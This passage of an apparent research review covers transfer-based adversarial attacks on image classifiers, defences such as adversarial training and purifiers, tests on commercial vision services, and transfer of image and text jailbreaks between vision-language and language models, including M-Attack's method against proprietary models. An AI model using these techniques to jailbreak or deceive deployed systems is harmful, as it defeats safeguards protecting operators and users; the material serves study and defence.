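The experiments used a ResNet-152 as the substitute and 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The average number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,309 to 745 for Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 for VGG-16 and from 673 to 265 for ResNet-50. Success rates stayed above 98 per cent. The proportional saving was largest for ResNet-50, the target most like the substitute. The substitute's gradient was most useful in the first steps and then diverged from the target's, so the attack gradually relied more on its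 own queries.

P-RGF keeps the noise within a fixed budget instead of shrinking it. It uses the substitute at every step, whereas CAB uses it only to produce a finished example at the start.

### What image files do to small perturbations

Lossy image compression discards detail to make a file smaller, regardless of the effect on any classifier. It can destroy a perturbation by accident, but it is unrelated to noise compression. Three common operations remove noise in different ways.

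**Rounding** each colour to a whole number from 0 to 255, as happens when a picture is saved, erases any change of less than half a step if the original values were whole. The Boundary Attack's median result on ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 of a step. Unless that noise is concentrated in a few pixels, saving the picture would remove nearly all of it. Minimum-noise results like this one therefore measure how close a model's boundary is but don't show that an attack would survive in an image file. PAR avoids the problem by rounding before each query.

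**Resizing** an image to make it smaller averages neighbouring pixels, so noise that alternates between +16 and −16 from one pixel to the next can cancel completely, while a shift of +16 across a whole region survives.

**JPEG** cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns. Suppose the step is 20 and a pattern in the original has a strength of 41, which JPEG stores as 40. If the noise raises it to 47, JPEG still stores 40 and the noise is gone. If the noise raises it to 53, JPEG stores 60, and the noise in that pattern grows from 12 to 20.

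These operations hardly affect perturbations that use the full budget. Zhao and colleagues crafted PGD examples on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 and submitted them to ResNets that first processed the image. The examples succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the defence rounded the colours to fewer levels, and 98.2 per cent when it randomly resized and padded the image. The targets were ResNets like the substitute, so these figures mainly measure how well the noise survives processing rather than how well it transfers between architectures. Zhao and colleagues note that such defences work against white-box attacks, whose perturbations are much smaller.

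Attacks that search by queries suffer much more. These are the success rates of RGF and P-RGF against Inception-v3:

| Processing before the classifier | RGF | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| JPEG | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.5% | 60.4% |

JPEG probably harms the search more than the finished example, because the final perturbations in this test are large, typically up to 8/255 per colour value. RGF's test nudges change each value by only about a fortieth of a step, and JPEG can round such differences away. Random resizing alone changes the loss from one query to the next, which hides the effect of the nudge. The substitute's gradient doesn't pass through the target's processing, which would explain why the gradient helps so much more here than against an undefended model.

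### How visible a budget of 16/255 is

A change of 16 steps is about 6 per cent of the full colour range. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the noise from strong attacks of this size as visible, with coloured speckles and rings around edges. A person would still recognise the object but might notice something wrong with the picture.

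The budget caps the change per colour value without fixing how many values reach the cap. Zhao and colleagues scored 23 attacks at 16/255 with several measures of image quality. The table also includes LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images and is 0 for identical ones. The typical change comes from their average signal-to-noise ratios:

| Attack | Typical change, in steps | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on Inception-v3 |
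|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.71 | 0.175 | 43.6% |
| PGD with momentum (MI) | 14.6 | 0.58 | 0.290 | 55.8% |
| Random resizing (DI) | 10.2 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 69.8% |
| Important features (FIA) | 12.0 | 0.65 | 0.225 | 88.4% |
| Robust substitute (RFA) | 15.1 | 0.75 | 0.226 | 66.0% |
| Trained generator (CDA) | 15.7 | 0.61 | 0.337 | 97.8% |

They conclude that all existing transfer attacks sacrifice stealth, but how much they sacrifice varies widely. Momentum visibly degrades the image, whereas random resizing transfers better and leaves the image almost as clean as PGD does. Random resizing does score worse than PGD on FID (66.1 compared with 33.8). But FID compares sets of images by the features of an Inception network, so it may rise because an attack fools such networks, even if people see no difference.

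All these scores are stand-ins for human judgement. *SCOOTER* (2025) asked people to judge adversarial images and compared their answers with the number of models each image fooled. It found no consistent link for most of the attacks. Those attacks had no limit on the change per pixel, so the result doesn't directly apply to noise within a budget of 16/255.

Dai and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a single budget. They varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. At 16/255, PGD has the lowest LPIPS of the seven attacks they tested, but its average success rate is only 32 per cent, even when the average includes the substitute model. Stronger attacks reach that rate with a much smaller budget, and their images then score better than PGD's on the reported image-quality measures.

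They also propose ST, an addition to existing attacks that compresses the noise during crafting, without any queries. It adds a penalty on the largest entry of the perturbation δ to the usual objective:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -L(f'(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The perturbation's largest entry usually still reaches ε, but Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by reducing how many entries do. With MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, ST lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and cut the perturbation's L2 norm by roughly a quarter, as estimated from the signal-to-noise ratio. Average success rose slightly, from 42.9 to 44.2 per cent. At least a quarter of that attack's noise was therefore not needed to fool these targets, and ST removed it without any knowledge of them.

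The reduction is smaller for attacks that transfer well. For OPS, ST lowered LPIPS from 0.293 to 0.257, and success fell from 96.1 to 95.7 per cent. The choice of attack affects LPIPS more than ST does. With a ViT as the substitute and success at about 63 per cent, OPS with ST had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 to 0.320 for three attacks designed to be inconspicuous. ST improved LPIPS by only about 7 per cent on average with this substitute at 16/255, so most of the advantage probably comes from OPS, which needs far less noise to reach the same success rate.

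## Defended models and commercial image services

Most of the targets so far were ordinary classifiers that received the attacker's image unchanged. Adversarial training defends a classifier by making it less sensitive to small changes in the image, while a purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the image is classified. With either defence, noise that fools the substitute may have little effect on the target. Commercial services add another obstacle, because the attacker doesn't know the model, its training data or how the service processes an image before classifying it.

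### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits the network to the worst version of each training image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner part is an attack on the current network, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. A feature that the attack can reverse no longer helps lower the loss, so the network has to rely on other features.

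Adversarial training stops most transferred examples when the perturbation budget is small. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with examples crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50. They used a budget of 4/255 and only images that both models classified correctly. PGD examples fooled the defended model 0.4 per cent of the time and OPS examples 2.2 per cent, although the two models share an architecture. The same OPS examples fooled undefended models of three other architectures 14.3 per cent of the time on average.

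The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared an undefended ResNet-50 with the most robust public version. The undefended model classified 80.4 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and the robust one 63.0 per cent.

Finding the worst perturbation takes several gradient computations per training image, so early adversarial training on ImageNet used a single step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can give a false impression of robustness. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust to perturbations or by curving its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step points in a useless direction.

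An Inception-v3 trained this way did the second. A direct single-step attack with a perturbation size of 16/256 made it misclassify 26.6 per cent of the images, not far above the 22.0 per cent it misclassified when they were unaltered. The same attack crafted on an undefended Inception-v4 raised the error rate to 36.3 per cent, so the attack worked better without access to the target. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the direct attack's error rate to 64.8 per cent.

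Ensemble adversarial training also uses perturbations crafted on other, fixed networks. The network can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, with the worst result from a set of attacks crafted on networks that the training had not used:

| Target and training | Unaltered images | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% |
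| Inception-v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 1.6 points in this test, but direct iterative attacks still succeed, so the operator has to keep the model secret. The test also used only simple attacks, such as FGSM and PGD.

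Tramèr and colleagues' Inception-ResNet-v2 led the first round of the 2017 NIPS competition, classifying 95.3 per cent of the adversarial images correctly. A denoiser won the final with the same average, but its lowest accuracy against any attack was 11.8 per cent. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 per cent, randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' model.

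### Training against public models

PubDef relies entirely on attacks crafted on other models. Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can download any public model but can't train or fine-tune one, and can't query the target many times. The defender can download the same models, craft the likely attacks in advance and minimise

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}), y)$$

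where *x*ᵢ^adv comes from the *i*-th combination of public model and attack, and πᵢ is the weight of that combination. In practice, drawing one combination at random for each training step works about as well as using them all.

Training a single model against several sources did better than choosing secretly among specialised models. With four models, each trained against one source, the defender could expect 73.0 per cent accuracy if both sides chose optimally. One model trained against all four sources scored between 90.4 and 96.3 per cent, depending on the source.

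The source models need to differ in their training. For CIFAR-10, PubDef uses one ordinary model, two adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets (ℓ∞ and ℓ₂), and one trained to withstand image corruption such as blur. Leaving out the ℓ₂ model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four added only about one point.

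The next table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the most successful of 264 attacks (24 public models times 11 methods). PubDef had trained against only three or four of these:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
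| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef is better on both measures and loses less than two points of ordinary accuracy. The zeros for the undefended models are unusually low for transferred attacks, which suggests that some public models were very similar to them.

How well PubDef protects a model depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker with direct access to the model can use PGD to reduce its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a score-based attack with 1,000 queries reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for adversarial training. Adding random noise to every input largely countered the query attack, raising these figures to 79.8 and 78.9 per cent, but it lowered PubDef's ordinary accuracy to 88.9 per cent. An attacker could also train a private substitute that the defender has never seen.

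### Purifiers and the benchmark's defences

Three of the benchmark's five defences, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are purifiers. A fourth, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. DiffPure adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild a natural-looking image in many small steps.

These are the untargeted success rates in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, at a budget of 16/255, with Swin as an undefended target for comparison:

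| Attack | Swin | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 15.7% | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 28.1% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 19.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| LTP | 94.1% | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| MEF | 88.3% | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 96.3% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
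| DRA | 86.4% | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

The figures for adversarial training and RS include errors that these models would probably make even without an attack, so I-FGSM has almost no effect on either. HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, stops weak attacks but gives almost no protection against strong ones. NRP does poorly against every attack in the table.

Adversarial training, RS and DiffPure give much better protection, even against some attacks that almost always succeed on undefended models. LTP, which trains a generator to change an image's internal features, fools Swin on 94.1 per cent of the images but DiffPure on only 26.0 per cent. TIM, by contrast, is weaker than MI-FGSM against Swin but more than twice as successful against DiffPure, probably because its blurred gradients produce coarse noise that survives the denoising.

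OPS and DRA fool models defended by adversarial training, RS or DiffPure far more often than the other attacks in the table do. If the adversarially trained model misclassifies 38 per cent of the images without an attack, OPS fools it on about 37 per cent of the rest and DRA on about 53 per cent. If the RS model misclassifies 26 per cent without an attack, OPS fools it on about 59 per cent of the rest and DRA on about 81 per cent.

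OPS uses noisy copies of the image, which favour perturbations that still work in heavy noise. This may help it against RS and DiffPure, which both add noise. DRA fine-tunes the substitute so that its gradients follow the statistical distribution of real images in each class. DRA's perturbations should therefore make an image less typical of its class, which could affect a robust model too. The benchmark does not test either explanation directly.

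The large budget may also matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can succeed by damaging the image in general, without exploiting a weakness that the models share. In their tests on three undefended models, OPS averaged 71.9 per cent at 16/255 and 14.3 per cent at 4/255. But PGD averaged only 6.2 per cent at 16/255, so damage can't explain the whole result, and OPS must also find a better direction for its noise.

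### Shared weaknesses within a defence family

A company might keep its purifier secret and expect an attacker who practises on a different one to fail. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this with PGDTransfer, a form of PGD that attacks a substitute purifier and a classifier together. Many purifiers are random, so the attack averages the loss over *K* runs, usually five:

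$$J(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\left(f(g_s(x';\omega_k)),\, y\right)$$

Here *g*ₛ is the substitute purifier, ω_k is the randomness in run *k*, and *f* is the classifier. The main substitute was DDIM, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, and the alternative was a simple blur that averages neighbouring pixels. The budget was 4/255, and all the images were ones that an unprotected ResNet-50 classified correctly:

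| Target purifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | Success of PGD on the classifier alone | Success through blur | Success through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.4% | 87.6% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 97.8% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Ordinary PGD has almost no effect on DiffPure, which already gets 4.8 per cent of the unaltered images wrong. Attacking through DDIM raises the success rate to 63.6 per cent. Across all eight purifiers, which also include filters and JPEG compression, the average is about 79 per cent. (The published 80.4 per cent includes the classifier without a purifier.)

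The attacker in this experiment knows the classifier exactly, because the substitute and target systems share the same ResNet-50. The results through the blur show that this knowledge isn't enough, but an attacker who had to guess both the classifier and the purifier would probably succeed less often. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the purifier gives little protection to a public classifier, but it doesn't measure the protection when the classifier is secret too.

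Adversarial examples transfer much less between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. PGD examples crafted on one of four such classifiers fooled the other three on an average of 5.8 per cent of the images, but even direct attacks on the four succeeded only 14.2 to 42.0 per cent of the time.

The researchers also mapped which colour values in an image still affected each purifier's output, and found that the maps were similar for every pair of purifiers. This is weaker evidence than the attack results, since two maps can be similar simply because both mark most values as sensitive. If each map independently marked 80 per cent of values as sensitive (+1) and 20 per cent as smoothed out (−1), their expected cosine similarity would be 0.36.

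### Smoother models in an ensemble

Another defence combines several models so that an attack has to fool most of them. It works best if the models make different mistakes, but making each one more robust can make their mistakes more similar.

*LOTOS* (2024) studies this for smoothness. A model *g* has a Lipschitz constant of *L* if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs, so a low *L* limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. Lowering it made each model more robust but also raised the rate at which adversarial examples transferred between the ensemble's members.

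Smoothing can make an ensemble easier to fool even if it makes each model harder to fool. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 30 per cent of the images, and the models fail independently. The attack then fools at least two of them, and so the ensemble, on 21.6 per cent. If smoothing lowers each model's rate to 25 per cent but makes all three fail on the same images, the ensemble's rate rises to 25 per cent.

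LOTOS trains the members of an ensemble to be sensitive to different directions. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) explains in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* that each layer amplifies some directions in its input more than others. LOTOS pushes the most amplified directions in corresponding layers of any two members towards being perpendicular, so a perturbation that grows strongly in one model should grow less in the other. For ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under black-box attack by 6 percentage points. Adding LOTOS to earlier ensemble defences raised their accuracy under attack by up to 10.7 points.

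### Tests on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial services: Alibaba's Aliyun, Baidu Cloud, AWS Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision. For object recognition, they trained substitutes on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. They used 180 combinations of architecture, depth, pretraining, training data and attack method, and with each combination they crafted adversarial examples from 200 photographs, 36,000 in all. They also ran tests on classifying faces as male or female.

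Success was hard to define because a service may return several labels at once, and its labels rarely match ImageNet's. For a picture of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in that order of confidence. The researchers set a minimum confidence for each service and listed by hand which labels counted as equivalent. An attack succeeded if none of the labels that met the minimum was equivalent to the correct one. They also measured the matching rate, which is how often the service returned an equivalent of the substitute's wrong label.

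With randomly chosen settings, Mao and colleagues fooled the services on 6 to 23 per cent of the object images, depending on the service, and the matching rate was 3 to 10 per cent. Always using FGSM raised the first rate by 7.3 percentage points and the second by 2.1. Papernot and colleagues had far higher success rates against digit classifiers on commercial platforms, but they trained their substitutes on the targets' outputs and allowed much larger perturbations.

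Several laboratory findings did not carry over:

| Earlier laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Simpler substitutes transfer better | A medium depth was best; VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 |
| VGG substitutes transfer far better than others | All the architectures did about equally well |
| A larger lead in the substitute's raw scores improves transfer | Often no effect; the lead in probabilities was a better guide |
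| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Low but clearly positive matching rates |

Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how much the loss varied, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters, so the first result isn't a direct contradiction. The matching rates may overstate targeted success, because the substitutes had only ten classes and broad labels such as "Team Sport" could count as a match.

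Pretraining the substitute on all of ImageNet raised the matching rate but lowered the misclassification rate. If pretraining had simply made the substitute more like the target, both rates should have risen, so it is hard to treat similarity between models as a single quantity.

FGSM did better than PGD on the services, as it had in earlier laboratory tests. This may be because FGSM's perturbations are longer. A perturbation's ℓ₂ length correlated with misclassification at 0.8, while the largest change to any colour value had almost no correlation once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers suggest instead that the gradient at the original image transfers best, but the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

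The tests included none of the methods designed to improve transfer, such as momentum or random resizing, and the substitutes had little training data. An attacker with these methods and more data would probably have succeeded more often against the same services. The rates also date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models that providers use now.

### What laboratory tests assume about the attacker

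Researchers who measure success rates in the laboratory usually assume that the attacker knows more than these services reveal. Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

In most transfer attacks, the substitute's training data match the target's completely. A researcher who attacks one public ImageNet model through another gets this match without collecting any images, because the substitute was already trained on the same data and labels as the target. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues works this way too.

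An attacker who wants to fool a private medical classifier is more likely to have many loosely related images, such as ImageNet photographs, than images like those used to train the classifier. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone who has enough data to train good models but whose data matches the target's only partly or not at all. Most of the transfer attacks they found for poorly matched data started from a pretrained model.

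These tests also often give the attacker unrealistic feedback. Services commonly return scores for a few top labels, but only one of the surveyed attacks was designed for that. The researchers built a stronger attack for this setting, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly outperformed it.

One transfer attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 was most successful after about ten steps, although the loss on its substitute models kept rising after that. In a laboratory test, a researcher can check the target after every step and report the peak success rate, but an attacker who sees only the substitutes has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

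## Transfer between vision-language models and between language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It has no fixed list of classes, so attacks on it can have different goals. One is misdescription, such as making the model describe an altered photograph of a dog as a plate of food. Another is jailbreaking, where the input makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

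Two studies in 2024 found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks. There had been good reason to expect it, because perturbed images transfer between classifiers, and Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that adversarial text crafted on open language models also jailbroke proprietary ones, including GPT-4.

### Failed transfer of image jailbreaks

Many open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts these into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested attacks on more than 40 such models. They crafted each image to work with many harmful requests, and it always jailbroke the model it was crafted on. It had little or no effect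 on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images crafted on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group, although larger ensembles do help against classifiers.

The team then tried nearly identical models. Four of them started with the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, and learned from overlapping data. An image crafted on one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. Images also transferred partially to later checkpoints of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. They did not transfer at all to a model whose only difference was an extra first stage that trained just the projector. Images crafted on eight near-identical models together transferred almost fully to a ninth,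 unless the ninth was the one with the extra stage. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transfer is impossible.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, which converts images and text into one shared set of tokens and has no separate projector. Their images raised the share of harmful answers from Chameleon-7B from 2.5 per cent to as much as 72.5 per cent. With the same images, the share was 0.0 per cent on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6 it was 10.0 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80. The researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so a tight limit can't explain why the images failed to transfer.

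Converting a picture into tokens blocks the gradient, so the researchers approximated that step. One type of image stopped working even on Chameleon-7B when the model used its normal conversion, so its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. The other type still succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests under normal conversion, but it didn't transfer either.

Adversarial text transferred better in the same study, but not reliably. Text crafted on Chameleon-7B scored 7.5, 21.3 or 41.3 per cent on LLaVA-1.6, depending on how many requests the researchers used to craft it. It never exceeded 6.3 per cent on Chameleon-30B.

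### Perturbing the input or the representation

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that a perturbation of the input can transfer because all the models receive the same input, while a perturbation of one model's internal representation transfers only if the other model's representation is aligned with it.

Suppose one network represents a picture by two numbers, (*a*, *b*), and outputs the first. A second network stores them as (*b*, *a*) and outputs the second. Both output *a*, so any change to the pixels affects their outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

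In the general case, let φ(*x*) be a representation of *H* numbers and *w* a list of weights, so that the first network computes *f*(*x*) = *w*·φ(*x*). The second network rotates the representation by a matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w, \qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

If an attacker adds the same perturbation δ to both representations, the outputs become

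$$w\cdot(\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot\delta, \qquad \tilde w\cdot(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot Q\delta$$

With a limit of ε on the length of δ, the best attack on the first network is δ = ε*w*/‖*w*‖. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. This cosine has the same role as gradient alignment has for perturbations of the pixels.

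If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection, *Qw* is equally likely to point in any direction. *R* then averages zero, has a variance of 1/*H*, and has a typical size of

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For *H* = 1,000, this is √(2/3,142) ≈ 0.025. The perturbation typically keeps about 2.5 per cent of its effect, and half the time it pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Strong transfer is very unlikely, because the probability that |*R*| reaches *t* is at most 2exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2). This bound is about 1.4 per cent for *t* = 0.1 and about four in a billion for *t* = 0.2.

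By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the typical size of the harm falls only as 1/√*H*, where *H* is the number of dimensions, so it halves when *H* quadruples. They write that the size falls exponentially with *H*, but by their formula it is the chance of strong transfer that does.

The other half of the result is that input perturbations transfer perfectly, which must happen because the two networks are built to compute the same function. Real models agree on most ordinary inputs but can respond differently to perturbed ones, as the partial transfer between classifiers shows.

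### Tests on classifiers and language models

To test the explanation on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that made the attacked networks assign all of them to a chosen wrong class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the representation at one of several layers. The pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well on networks that were not used in the search. The representation perturbations also fooled the attacked networks but were far less successful on the others. Of these, the perturbations at the first layer transferred best, possibly because the networks' representations had diverged least there.

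The contrast is clear, but the perturbation budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about 64/255, eight times the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size could contain visible parts of the chosen class, which would make transfer through the pixels easy.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues compared text with "soft prompts", lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. Soft prompts crafted on one model mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width, but they transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. The optimisation was unstable and its success varied widely between random seeds, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

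Their measurements of the models' representations fit the theory well. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a set of inputs is arranged in each representation, ignoring rotations, and some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on it. Two models can therefore arrange inputs in nearly the same way and still have no coordinates in common, as in the derivation.

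### How well adversarial text transfers

Text attacks don't automatically transfer between language models, even though all of these models take words as input. Gupta and colleagues crafted adversarial text on pairs of vision-language models, without any pictures, and tested it on 14 others. The success rate for a single text ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It tended to be higher when the models contained the same language model, while a shared vision encoder made little difference. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that transfer depended on the target model, the request and the particular text.

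Fine-tuning can block transfer within one architecture. In *Snare* (2026), adversarial text crafted on three base models almost never worked on versions of the same models that had received defensive training. Because that training was designed to stop such attacks, the result is better evidence of the defence's effect than of how ordinary fine-tuning affects transfer.

Text can also overfit to the request it was crafted on. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that, on one model, fifty times as much optimisation raised success on other requests only from 30 to 36 per cent. Texts that fitted their original request poorly had a 71.3 per cent success rate on other requests, compared with 46.3 per cent for texts that fitted it well. These figures measure transfer between requests, not between models, but the pattern resembles overfitting to a substitute.

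### An image is also a shared input

The theory has trouble with the case it was meant to explain. Schaeffer and colleagues changed pixels, and every vision-language model can receive the same pixels, so their change was an input perturbation by the derivation's own definition. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that a picture acts more like a perturbation of its internal state. This analogy doesn't follow from the mathematics. If two vision-language models computed the same function of picture and text, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them.

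A more concrete explanation involves the projector. Just after the projector, no two models that the team compared represented the same pictures similarly. By the final layer, models with the same kind of language model represented them similarly again. An image jailbreak has to pass through the projector, so it may come to depend on details specific to one projector. This would explain why sharing an encoder or a language model didn't help in the 2024 tests, and why an extra training stage for the projector was enough to stop transfer.

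Gupta and colleagues also bypassed the encoder and projector and perturbed the representation that enters the language model, and these perturbations transferred. This supports the projector explanation but undermines the simple contrast between inputs and representations, because perturbing a representation worked where perturbing the pixels had failed. Transfer seems to depend on whether the two models process the perturbed signal in the same way from that point on. The similarity measurements don't fully capture this, since the models' representations of ordinary pictures were dissimilar at the same point.

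### Making proprietary models describe another picture

Misdescription attacks show that perturbed images can transfer to large vision-language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which crafts images on public CLIP encoders without querying the target. It alters a source image *x* until the encoders represent it like an unrelated target picture *x*ₜ:

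$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\left(f_j(T(x+\delta)),\,f_j(T'(x_t))\right)$$

Here *f*ⱼ is one of *m* encoders, and *T* and *T′* are random crops, redrawn at every step. The attack compares two pictures within each encoder and changes only the pixels, so the encoders don't need common coordinates. The same pixel changes only need to make each encoder respond as if it were shown the target picture.

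The attack transfers better because it uses crops. When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead, the altered image came closest to the target picture on the substitutes but had the lowest success rate on the proprietary models, another case of overfitting to the substitute.

In the tests of M-Attack, the target model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions were. A rating above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as success. At a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent against Claude 3.5. The threshold is lenient, since GPT-4o's description matched all the keywords for the target picture in only 13 per cent of cases.

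Two later studies tested newer models. One of them, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), presents VISTA, which hides parts of the source picture and checks how an open vision-language model's answers change. It then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that affect the answers most. One version queries the target model to do this, but the results below are for the version that doesn't.

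*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which makes M-Attack's gradients more consistent from step to step. In M-Attack, gradients from successive steps were almost perpendicular, and on a vision transformer, even a slight shift of the crop changes which pixels fall into each patch. Averaging over ten crops per step, along with other changes, raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2. M-Attack-V2 also uses images similar to the target image as extra targets.

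| Target | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 93% (VISTA) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 81% (VISTA) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 64% (VISTA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% (M-Attack-V2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% (M-Attack-V2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% (M-Attack-V2) |

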